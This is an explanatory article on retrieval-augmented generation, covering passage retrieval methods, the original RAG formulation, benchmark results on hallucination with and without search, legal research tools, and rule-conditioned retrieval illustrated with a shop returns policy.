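# Retrieval-augmented generation: how it grounds the answers of language models, and where it falls short in applying rules

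## What is retrieval-augmented generation, and what does it mean to ground an answer?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a language model. A search program first fetches text relevant to the question from a collection of documents and adds it to the model's input. The model can then draw on that text when it writes its answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), Tang, Li and colleagues call RAG the default way to adapt a model to knowledge it did not learn in training. Companies use it in customer-service chatbots that search their help pages, and lawyers and doctors use it to search case files and medical records.

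An answer is grounded when the supplied documents support its claims. A grounded answer can still be false, because the documents can be false. It can also be true in general but the wrong decision for the person who asked.

### Why a model's memory is not enough

A language model learns by predicting text, and this training encodes many facts in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A model can usually say correctly where the Louvre is, for example, without consulting any documents. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* why the facts stored in the parameters are not enough.

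A language model's training ends on some date, so its training text contains nothing about later events. If a shop changed its returns policy last week, the model can at best reproduce the old one. The training text also leaves out most of the documents an organisation needs to consult, such as personal email, health records and internal manuals.

Language models also give fluent but wrong answers, which researchers call hallucinations. Jurafsky and Martin cite a 2024 test by Dahl and colleagues in which language models hallucinated on 69% to 88% of legal questions. Those models are old now, but newer ones still fail on exact details of rules. In *GT-FENG*, Feng (2026) asked nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 153 questions about income limits in Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. Each model answered every question twice, and in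 981 of the 1,377 pairs of answers it gave the same wrong figure both times. Repeating the question would not have exposed those errors. The tone of an answer is little help either, since models often state wrong answers with complete confidence.

Tang and colleagues give several reasons why fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the missing documents, is often not a good solution. It requires access to the model's parameters, which the providers of closed models do not give. Its cost grows with the amount of text, and it can damage abilities the model already had. Replacing a file in a searchable collection is much easier than retraining the model.

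### From document to answer

*Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim et al., 2026) divides the standard procedure into two phases, preparing the documents in advance and answering each question as it comes in.

Preparation starts with dividing the documents into passages, often called chunks, because most documents are too long to serve as units of search. Lewis and colleagues divided Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. In the default settings that OpenAI documents for its file search tool, a passage is 800 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and shares 400 of them with the next. A cut at a fixed length often falls in the middle of a thought, and the overlap lets both halves appear in the same passage. Cutting at the ends of sentences or sections also helps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this, along with keeping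 headings and dates attached to each passage. Whatever the method, the documents are divided before any questions are asked, so the designer has to guess which sentences will need to stay together.

Next, a model called an encoder turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text in such a way that texts of similar meaning lie close together. OpenAI's default is 256 numbers per passage. The system stores all these lists in an index. When a question arrives, the system embeds it too and looks for the passages closest to it. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which treats the two lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

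$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d})=\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{|\mathbf{q}|\,|\mathbf{d}|}$$

Here **q** is the embedding of the question and **d** is that of the passage. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. Dividing by the lengths of the arrows means that only their direction affects the score. For lists of two numbers, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while the same question and a passage at (4, −3) score 0. Comparing the question with every passage in a collection of millions would take too long, so large systems use an approximate nearest-neighbour index, which finds close passages quickly but occasionally misses one.

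An older way of ranking, still in wide use, looks for shared words. Its best-known formula is BM25, which adds up a score for each word *t* in the question *q*:

$$\mathrm{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\log\left(\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}_t}\right)\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tf}_{t,d}}{k\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{|d_{\mathrm{avg}}|}\right)+\mathrm{tf}_{t,d}}$$

*N* is the number of passages in the collection and df the number that contain the word, so the first factor is larger for rare words. In Jurafsky and Martin's example of Shakespeare's 37 plays, "Romeo" occurs in only one and gets a weight of 1.57, while "good" occurs in all of them and gets 0. The second factor grows with tf, the number of times the word occurs in the passage *d*, but levels off. In a passage of average length, with *k* set to the common value of 1.2, one occurrence contributes 0.45 and ten contribute 0.89. The setting *b*, usually 0.75,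 corrects for length, since a long passage will contain more of almost any word.

BM25 relies on shared words, so if the customer writes "send back" and the policy uses "return", those words add nothing to the score. Embeddings handle such paraphrases well but are less dependable on names, product codes and other rare strings that need an exact match. Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the rankings. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide describes a search service that lets developers set how much each search counts. With either search or both, the ranking measures how much a passage resembles the question, not whether the passage applies to the case.

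This first search has to be fast, which makes it less accurate. The encoder processes the question and the passages separately, so the system can prepare every passage in advance, but the encoder can't compare the words of the question with those of a passage. A reranker can, because it takes the question and one passage together and scores the pair. Running it on the whole collection for every question would take far too much computation, so the system uses it only to reorder the best candidates from the first search.

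The system then assembles the prompt, the text the language model receives. In the textbook's version, the top *k* passages come first, then an instruction such as "Based on these texts, answer this question", then the question. OpenAI's tool includes at most 20 passages by default. Adding more does not always help, because models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long input.

Finally, the model writes the answer. If asked what year *The Magic Flute* premiered, it should answer "1791" and cite the page that gives the date. The simplest way to get such citations is to ask for them in the prompt. They let a reader check the answer, which an answer from memory does not. But they don't show where the answer came from, since, as Tang and colleagues point out, a model may produce the answer from memory and merely attach a suitable source. To test whether the answer depends on the passage,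 an experimenter has to remove the passage or replace it with a contradictory one and see whether the answer changes.

### The original formulation, and what became of it

Lewis and colleagues built something more tightly joined than this. Their retriever used BERT, an encoder that turned questions and passages into embeddings, and their generator was BART, a language model of 400 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. For a question *x*, the retriever picked the top *k* passages and gave each passage *z* a probability, higher the better its embedding matched that of the question. The generator then worked out how probable an answer *y* would be if it had that one passage to go on. The overall probability of the answer is the sum over the passages, each weighted by the retriever's probability:

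$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k}p_\eta(z\mid x)\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_\theta(y_i\mid x,z,y_{1:i-1})$$

η and θ stand for the parameters of the retriever and the generator. The product runs over the *N* tokens of the answer, since the generator writes one token at a time and each depends on those before it. Suppose the search returns two passages, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and that "1791" has a probability of 0.9 given the first and 0.2 given the second. The total probability of "1791" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

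This version, RAG-Sequence, treats a single passage as the source of the whole answer and then averages over which passage that might be. The team also tried a version called RAG-Token, which takes the sum afresh at every token:

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\prod_{i=1}^{N}\,\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k}p_\eta(z\mid x)\,p_\theta(y_i\mid x,z,y_{1:i-1})$$

Different parts of an answer can then come from different passages. When the system wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, one passage had the most influence as the system began the title *A Farewell to Arms*, and another as it began *The Sun Also Rises*. After the first word of each title, the passages had more equal influence, apparently because BART could complete the titles from what it had learned in training.

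The sum let Lewis and colleagues train the system on questions and their answers, without labels for which passage to retrieve. They adjusted the system to make the correct answers more probable. Since the retriever's probabilities are part of the formula, this also trained the retriever to favour passages that helped. They trained the generator and the question encoder but left the passage embeddings unchanged, because repeatedly recomputing all 21 million would have required too much processing.

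They also tested whether replacing the documents would update the answers without retraining any part of the system. They listed 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked the system who held each one, using an index of Wikipedia from one date or the other. With the matching index, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. With the other date's index, it named 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders correctly.

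Systems still keep knowledge separate from the model in that way, but they no longer use most of the mathematics. In the standard practice that Tang and colleagues describe, the language model is frozen, meaning that building the system doesn't change its parameters, and the passages go into the prompt together. The model processes them all at once rather than summing over them, which lets it compare or combine them. Any weighting happens inside the model, where no explicit probability shows how much each passage counted. The main advantage is that this works with any model that accepts a long enough prompt, including closed ones. Some researchers still train the retriever and the generator together, and many newer systems let the model decide when to search and what to search for.

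The simple arrangement of one search followed by one answer is still the usual point of comparison. A retrieval-only baseline gives retrieved text to a model and accepts its answer, with no separate step to check conditions or compute the result. The model may do some checking as it writes, but nothing else in the system ensures that it does, or that it checks correctly.

### Supported, true, and right for the case

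It is easiest to check whether the documents support an answer, because this requires only the answer and the documents. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) reports such a test on systems that answer questions about past conversations. A second model classified each factual claim in an answer as supported, unsupported, contradicted or unverifiable. It received neither the reference answers nor any indication of which answers were correct, so its classifications concerned only support.

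Whether an answer is grounded is a separate question from whether it is true. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of Australia, when the retrieved documents cover the country's population and largest cities but not its government. If the model answers "Canberra", it is right, but the answer is ungrounded, and a model that goes beyond its documents in this way will give a false answer whenever its memory is wrong. On one set of questions, the system built by Lewis and colleagues was still right 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the correct answer, using clues in the passages or memory. An answer can also be grounded but false, if it faithfully repeats a mistaken document. Lewis and colleagues warned that Wikipedia, or any other source, will probably never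 be entirely factual. Retrieval tends to make factual answers more accurate, but how much it helps depends on the quality of the documents.

An answer can pass both of these tests and still be wrong for the case. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) describes how this happens in French tax law. The standard rate of corporate income tax was 33⅓% in 2018 and has been 25% since 2022. Both rates come from article 219 of the tax code, which kept its number when its content changed. A system that holds only the current code will tend to answer a question about 2018 with 25% and cite article 219. The article exists and the citation is accurate, but 25% is the current rate, not the one the taxpayer owed for 2018.

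Cymbler and colleagues asked eleven models 209 questions about past or future versions of the code. When the models could search only the current texts, they gave the right article and figure 2.7% of the time on average. With a date-aware search over all versions, they did so 98.3% of the time. The team deliberately kept questions that no model could answer from memory and whose answer, with one exception, was not in the current text, so the 2.7% figure does not describe legal RAG in general. The contrast does show that these models could answer correctly once they had the applicable version.

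Under Feng's definition, an answer is correct only if it matches the value that a rule sets for the exact combination of quantity, jurisdiction, date and legal definition in question. Asked for Oklahoma's Medicaid income limit for parents in July 2025, Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 41% of the federal poverty level. That is wrong for Oklahoma, but it is Iowa's current limit and matches two limits that Oklahoma used in earlier years, so anyone looking for a document to support the figure could find one.

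So checking a decision takes more than checking a fact. It requires the facts of the case as well as the documents, and it requires working out which rules those facts bring into play and what follows from them together. Feng's limits are single values that someone can look up. Many everyday policies also contain exceptions, fees and rules that modify one another, and even a short one is enough to show the difficulty. Take a shop with the following returns policy:

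1. Customers may return any item within 30 days of delivery for a full refund.
2. For electronics the limit is 14 days.
3. Opened electronics carry a 15% fee, unless faulty.
4. Customers may return a faulty item of any kind within 90 days.
5. The shop refunds gift-card purchases as store credit.

A customer wants to return a pair of $200 headphones that arrived 20 days ago. The customer has opened them, and one side is silent. The customer paid by gift card.

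The right answer is $200 in store credit, with no fee.

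## How far does retrieval make factual answers more accurate?

Answering the headphones question requires several of the shop's rules. Most tests of retrieval use simpler questions, more like "How many days do I have to return a laptop?", which a single line of the policy answers. Retrieval makes answers to such questions more accurate, sometimes greatly. The improvement depends mainly on whether the model could already answer correctly without retrieval and whether the search finds text that contains the answer.

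Retrieval made early language models more accurate. In 2020, a retrieval system built by Lewis and colleagues gave exactly the right answer to 44.5% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. A far larger model, with 11 billion parameters, scored 34.5% from memory alone. A year later, Shuster and colleagues found in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021) that chatbots invented far fewer facts when they could draw on retrieved Wikipedia passages. Today's models are much stronger and have memorized much more, so newer tests are needed to measure how much retrieval helps them.

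### The same model with and without search

The cleanest test keeps the model and the questions the same and only switches search on or off. SimpleQA, a standard test that OpenAI describes as four thousand fact-seeking questions with short answers, comes close to allowing this. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of the questions correctly and 40% incorrectly, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It declined to answer the other 5% or so. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model answered 95.1% correctly with web search. It adds that about 3% of SimpleQA's own answers are probably wrong, so there is little room left for improvement.

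A gain of 40 points is about as good as it gets. Each question in SimpleQA has one short, indisputable answer, which makes the set easy to solve by looking things up and hard to solve from memory. Errors in the benchmark don't explain the poor scores from memory either. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, removed duplicates and faulty labels and kept 1,000 questions. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still scored only 55.6 out of 100 from memory. (The score, called F1, combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share it gets right among those it attempts.)

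Search makes much less difference when the topic is well documented. LongFact, another benchmark, asks for detailed answers about people, places and broad concepts. Fan and colleagues put the GPT-5 models' error rate on it as low as about 1% of claims without browsing, which left hardly any errors for search to remove. With browsing, gpt-5-thinking got 0.7% to 0.8% of its claims wrong, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

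In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Google researchers Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested memory and search separately. They gave fifteen models 2,104 questions to answer from memory. Wikipedia contains the answer to each question, but five open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) had all failed to answer it correctly. For the search test, the team used 1,884 other questions and gave every model the same search engine. Many of these questions require several facts, such as the birth years of three boxers, which the model has to add together.

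Claude Opus 4.5 answered 30.6% of questions correctly on the test from memory and 73.2% on the test with search. GPT-5 went from 55.8% to 77.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 76.4% to 83.8%. These differences don't measure the effect of search, because the two tests contain different questions. But they show that a model with poor recall can be good at looking things up. Gemini 3 Pro led Claude Opus 4.5 by 46 points from memory but by only 11 with search. The models searched three to five times per question on average, so the search scores are for systems that decide what to look up next. A system that searches only once would probably do worse on such questions.

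Cheng and colleagues made one direct comparison of models with and without search, using questions that take two steps. They rewrote simple questions so that answering them requires identifying someone first. For example, "What is the birthplace of John Lennon" might become "What is the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse". The Gemini models available at the time got 30% of these right without search and 38% with it. This gain of 8 points is much smaller than the 40 points on SimpleQA. The Gemini models were older than gpt-5-thinking, which may explain part of the difference.

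Long answers are harder again, because they contain many claims. Fan and colleagues wrote or collected 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, and the model under test had to cite a source for its factual claims. A judging program then looked up each cited source, reading the full text where it could. It counted a claim as hallucinated if the source did not exist or did not support the claim. For programming it judged whole answers instead and looked for packages and functions that don't exist. These are the hallucination rates for the two models that the team tested both ways:

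| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by less than a third for GPT-5.2-thinking. Nearly all of Claude's gain came from research papers and medicine. In law, GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse with search than without. The rates without search probably overstate how often the answers were wrong, because a model without search also has to produce its references from memory, and a true claim with the wrong paper attached counts as hallucinated.

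The questions in *HalluHard* are deliberately difficult, and everyday error rates are lower. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives results for prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. Incorrect claims made up 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's total, compared with 12.7% for the older model o3. Both models could browse, so the difference comes from the models themselves or from how well they use what they find. The rates are approximate because a model graded the claims and agreed with human checkers on only 75% of them.

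Models have kept improving since. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on prompts chosen to provoke them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search, so recent progress on factual accuracy shouldn't all be credited to retrieval.

### When the search misses the document

A system can't answer from a document it doesn't find, so better search might lead to better answers. Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, using AGORA, a collection of 947 laws, regulations, standards and guidelines about AI, divided into 7,893 passages. They trained the search model on questions about these documents, with examples of relevant and irrelevant passages, and trained the language model, Mistral-7B, on people's choices between pairs of answers.

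Training the search put more relevant passages in the top five results but fewer in the top twenty. Mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.64 to 0.75 with the best training method. This measure gives a search a score of 1 if the first relevant passage comes top, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third and so on, then averages the scores over all the questions. The share of all relevant passages that appeared in the top five results also rose, from 22% to as much as 30%. But the share in the top twenty fell from 59% with the untrained search to between 48% and 51% with the trained versions.

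Training did not make the answers more accurate. On 300 questions drawn from expert commentary, Mistral scored 0.581 for accuracy with no documents, 0.605 with the untrained search, 0.580 with the trained search, and 0.559 with both components trained. GPT-5.4 scored 0.777 without documents or web search because it was a much stronger model.

Some of the questions concerned policies too recent to be in the collection. For these, the search returned older documents on the same subject, and Mistral used them as evidence. In other cases, Mistral attributed one country's rules to another, because many AI laws share the same vocabulary. Mathur and colleagues report that stronger retrieval sometimes led to more confident errors when the right document was missing, but they base this on individual cases and don't say how often it happened.

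Mistral-7B is a small model, and a larger one might have made better use of the passages. The gaps in the collection also put the retrieval systems at a disadvantage unrelated to their design. But real collections have gaps too, and a search that always returns its closest matches will return passages even when the answer is missing.

### When the passages are relevant but insufficient

A passage can be about the right subject and still not answer the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which famous laboratory had a room 404, after which the "Page Not Found" error was supposedly numbered. A passage explaining that a 404 error means the server can't find the page is highly relevant but doesn't help answer the question. A passage that mentions room 404 at CERN is enough to answer it.

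*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls retrieved text sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. The reader may have to combine several facts from the text, but not supply missing ones. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, since this shows that he lives in the French city.

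To judge sufficiency on a large scale, the team first labelled 115 pairs of questions and texts by hand, then had several models label the same pairs without seeing the correct answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with the human labels 93% of the time, so the team used it to sort questions from three benchmarks. One of these, MuSiQue, has questions that require several connected facts, and the supplied text was insufficient for 55.4% of those sampled.

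Ideally a model would answer when it has enough information and otherwise say that it doesn't know. The models of 2024 often failed to do this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without documents, but only 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from declining every question to declining 18.6%. This was partly because the documents let the models answer more questions correctly. But when the text was insufficient, the models still gave wrong answers in many cases where they should have declined. The effect was strongest in Gemma, a smaller model. Rashtchian and Juan report that it answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no text and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient text. The questions with insufficient text may have been harder, so the text probably doesn't account for the whole increase. Still, it seems that related material can make a model answer when it should decline.

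A system that refused to answer whenever the text was insufficient would lose many correct answers, because the larger models in the study were right on 35% to 62% of such questions. Sometimes a model could answer without the text, or the text supplied the one fact it was missing. Sometimes it could guess the answer to a yes-or-no question. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of whether it was right, and had the system decline when the combined score was low. Among the questions the system answered, this raised the share of correct answers by up to 2 to 10 points, depending on the model and the benchmark.

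Sufficient text can also support a wrong answer. By definition, the text only has to support a plausible answer, because a running system has no answer key to check against. Suppose a search of the shop's policy returns only the line that gives electronics a 14-day limit. That line looks sufficient to answer "How long do I have to return these headphones?", but it leaves out the 90-day limit for a faulty pair.

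### When the answer is in the text

A model can still answer wrongly from good passages if it misreads them. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) tests this reading step alone. Its questions are about invented companies, products and people, so no model could know the answers from training. Of the 114 questions, 54 had an answer in the supplied passages, another 54 were the same questions with the evidence removed, and the last six came with contradictory or incomplete evidence. For the answerable questions, each model received at least eight passages in random order, including some that shared words with the question but didn't help answer it.

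GPT-5 had the highest overall score of the fifteen models, with 87.2% in both the Japanese and the English version. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. One question asked for the prices of three meeting-room booking systems. One company's price list had notes that changed the price, but the model returned the basic fee for all three. When a large table had to be split across several passages, nearly all the models failed to extract the right figure, even though the team had repeated the column headings in each passage.

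The test is small. Apparently only a dozen questions require the model to combine separate documents, so one mistake on them lowers that score by about 8 points. The results for declining to answer are based on more questions, and they show a trade-off. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly declined 96.7% of the English questions it should have declined, the best score of any model, but it also declined 37% of the English questions it could have answered. The figures for GPT-5 were 93.3% and 9.3%. A company that wants its assistant to admit ignorance more often may also get fewer answers from it.

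Longer documents give a model more chances to make mistakes. The Grounding part of the FACTS tests gives a model a document and a request, and the model must write a long answer using only that document. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes the set as 1,719 examples with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, excluding mathematics and complex reasoning. Judging models check whether the answer meets the request and whether the document supports it. Cheng and colleagues reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 74.2%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 69.0%, although it had the best scores for both memory and search. Keeping to a supplied text seems to be a partly separate skill from knowing facts or finding them.

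A model sometimes strays from the retrieved text because it learned something different in training. Rashtchian and Juan mention a question about how many food allergens American labels must declare. The answer is nine, because sesame joined the list in 2023, but a lot of older text gives eight. A model that learned the older figure may repeat it even with the current list in its prompt. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, warn of a similar danger in law. When a special rule conflicts with a general one, a model may follow the general rule even when its prompt contains the special one, because it has probably seen far more text about the general rule.

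Retrieved text can also lead models to answer incorrectly when they would have been right from memory, as Joren and colleagues note, citing Wu and colleagues (2024). Telling a model always to trust its documents therefore isn't a complete solution, since the documents may be out of date or about something else. It is also hard to tell how many errors come from conflicts between memory and retrieved text. Joren and colleagues examined wrong answers to questions for which the text was sufficient. In some cases the model had failed to combine facts or do the arithmetic, and in others the source and the benchmark gave different answers. They could not identify the cause in a substantial number of cases.

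### When the citation does not support the claim

Citations are supposed to protect readers from these problems, and companies that sell legal research tools made them a selling point. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues, a team mostly from Stanford, tested these claims in the spring of 2024.

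The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the main test, so that they couldn't select the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams, and 70 depended on a particular court, place or date. Another 22 contained a false assumption that the tool ought to correct, and the remaining 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The team put the questions to Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and to two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. For comparison, they also asked GPT-4, which had no documents to search. People with legal training graded every response by hand, and another grader who checked a sample agreed with the original grades 85.4% of the time.

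Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers to 65% of the questions and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate was about as low as Lexis+ AI's, but largely because it gave an incomplete answer, or none, to more than 60% of the questions. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4. On direct answers alone, however, Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

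These numbers depend on what counts as a hallucination. Magesh and colleagues counted any response that contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. The vendors' statements suggest narrower definitions. LexisNexis promised only that its linked citations would be free of hallucinations, a promise it keeps, in a sense, if every link leads to a real document. One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to use the word only for invented cases and statutes. The researchers replied that, under such a definition, a tool could answer every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* and still count as free of hallucinations.

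The broader definition seems more useful for a lawyer. When the team asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it named a real case that another judge had decided. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court held. It also stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which is impossible. A lawyer can detect an invented case by searching for its name, but has to read a real case to find out that it says something else, and the tool was supposed to save that work.

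The definition is also strict, since one false statement makes the whole response count as a hallucination. This penalizes tools that write longer answers, and Westlaw's averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test, so the 2024 rates may not describe the tools lawyers use now.

The legal part of *HalluHard*, a later test, takes most of its questions from Magesh and colleagues but puts them to general-purpose models. With web search, 33.0% of the legal claims by Claude Opus 4.5 and 35.6% of those by GPT-5.2-thinking failed the check. These percentages are not comparable with the 17% and 33% from 2024, because they count single claims rather than whole responses and come from open web search rather than a legal database. But they suggest that the problem persisted after the models of 2024.

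Fan and colleagues also used their questions about research papers to measure separately the two ways a citation can fail. Without search, 38.6% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims had a faulty reference, for instance to a paper that doesn't exist. Search reduced this to 7.0%, and reduced the rate for GPT-5.2-thinking from 28.1% to 6.4%. By the vendors' narrow standard, search had nearly solved the problem. Claims that the cited source did not support were much more common and harder to eliminate. They fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude and only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT. One cause was that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the search results, so they often cited papers they had not read in full.

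### Questions that suit retrieval

Retrieval works best when one or a few passages state the answer outright, as with the questions in SimpleQA. Once the search has found such a passage, the model needs to do little more than copy a name, date or number, and the reader can check the result in a few seconds.

Results get worse the further the answer is from the text of any passage. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*, observe that single-step retrieval was not designed for questions that need several sources and steps. In their example, someone asks for the specifications of the server used in Project X. A search on those words will find documents about Project X, but the specifications may well be in another file, under the server's name. Finding that file takes a second search, using the name given in the first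 document.

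## Why is the most similar passage often not the rule that applies?

Most factual questions are about the same subject as the passage that answers them. Someone who asks how wide a highway is will find the answer on a page about that highway. Rules are harder to find by subject, because people write them in advance and in general terms. For example, the rule that decides the headphones case does not mention headphones or sound.

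Sun, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, give a formal version of this difference. Standard retrieval takes a case *x* and a document *D* and returns the *k* passages *c* whose embeddings lie closest to that of the case:

$$\mathcal{C}(x)=\operatorname{Top-}k_{\,c\in D}\ \cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{c})$$

A system that applies rules needs a different set:

$$\mathcal{R}^{*}(x)=\{\,r\in\mathcal{R}(D)\mid \mathrm{cond}(r)\ \text{holds for}\ x\,\}$$

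Here ℛ(*D*) stands for all the rules in the document and cond(*r*) for the condition of rule *r*. The set contains every rule whose condition the case meets, however the drafters worded it. A search for the top five passages always returns five, even if thirty rules apply to the case or none do.

### The headphones again

Suppose the customer writes, "I opened these headphones and one side makes no sound. Can I send them back?" The shop's order record shows that the headphones arrived 20 days ago and the customer paid by gift card.

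Four of the shop's five rules apply. The headphones arrived within 30 days (rule 1), they are electronics (rule 2), they are faulty and arrived within 90 days (rule 4), and the customer used a gift card (rule 5). Some of these rules conflict, and the system has to find them before it can work out which prevails. Rule 3, the 15% fee for opened electronics, does not apply because it exempts faulty items.

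A similarity search would probably still rank rule 3 first. Like the message, rule 3 concerns opened electronics, and it contains the word "faulty", though only to exclude faulty items. Rule 2 is also about electronics. Rule 4 decides the case, but it covers "a faulty item of any kind" and has little in common with a message about silent headphones. Rule 5 may also rank low, since the customer had no reason to mention the gift card. The gift card is in the order record, so a search that uses only the message can't match it.

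With five rules, the shop could simply put the whole policy in the prompt. But suppose its policy had hundreds of rules and the search missed one of these five. The other four would lead to these answers:

| Missing rule | Answer from the other four | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Full refund within 30 days | $200 in store credit, if the model assumes that refunds are full | Yes |
| 2. 14 days for electronics | $200 in store credit | Yes |
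| 3. 15% fee for opened electronics | $200 in store credit | Yes |
| 4. 90 days for faulty items | No refund, because the 14 days are over | No |
| 5. Store credit for gift cards | $200 in money | No |

So the system could answer this customer correctly without the two rules that most resemble the message, but it would need them for other customers. If the headphones worked and had arrived ten days ago, a system without rule 3 would refund $200 instead of $170. If they worked and had arrived 20 days ago, a system without rule 2 would accept a return that the shop should refuse. Retrieving only part of a rule can also cause mistakes. If a passage ended just before "unless faulty", the system might charge this customer the fee and refund only $170.

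### Selecting rules by their conditions

Sun and colleagues built a system, Task-Aligned Retrieval (TAG), that checks whether each rule's condition holds. It first turns the document into a list of rules. A language model picks out the sentences that require, forbid, recommend or permit something, and splits them until each piece has one condition and one action. It then rewrites the pieces so that another model can check the condition and carry out the action. For example, "the text is biased" is too vague to check, so a better condition is "the sentence makes a value judgement without attributing it to anyone". Finally, the first model looks for duplicates and conflicts, and an ordinary program checks that each rule's source text appears in the document.

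For each case, a language model selects rules by going through them one at a time and answering YES or NO to whether the case meets the rule's condition. If unsure, it should answer NO. In two of the three tasks, the model did not see the rules' actions. Sun and colleagues hid them because, they say, seeing them makes the model favour rules with appealing actions even when their conditions do not hold. A model then does the task using only the actions of the selected rules.

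For the headphones, such a system would check whether the item is faulty and arrived within 90 days, and rule 4 would pass even if it barely resembled the message. This takes far more computation than a similarity search, because a policy with 119 rules requires 119 separate judgements for every case.

The team tested TAG on three tasks. In the first, a model had to rewrite 107 sentences that Wikipedia editors had flagged between 2020 and 2024 for breaking the site's neutrality policy. One sentence called Hamas a "militant organization". A similarity search ranked a passage on how to describe political movements first, but the rule that applied was about stating disputed descriptions as fact in Wikipedia's own voice.

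In the second task, a model wrote 164 short Python programs and had to follow PEP 8, the language's style guide. In the third, taken from RuleArena, a benchmark of problems with real rulebooks, a model had to determine whether proposed basketball transactions complied with the NBA's 60,000-word labour agreement. If a transaction broke the rules, the model also had to name the transaction and the team responsible.

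These are the results with DeepSeek-V4 as the model. For similarity search, the team tried four settings, from the top 5 to the top 20 passages, and the table gives the best:

| Task | No rules | Best similarity search | All rules in the prompt | TAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, violations fixed | 32.7% | 60.8% | 63.5% | 68.2% |
| Python, style score out of 10 | 9.12 | 9.21 | 9.32 | 9.36 |
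| Basketball, fully correct | 42.9% | 43.6% | 39.7% | 44.2% |

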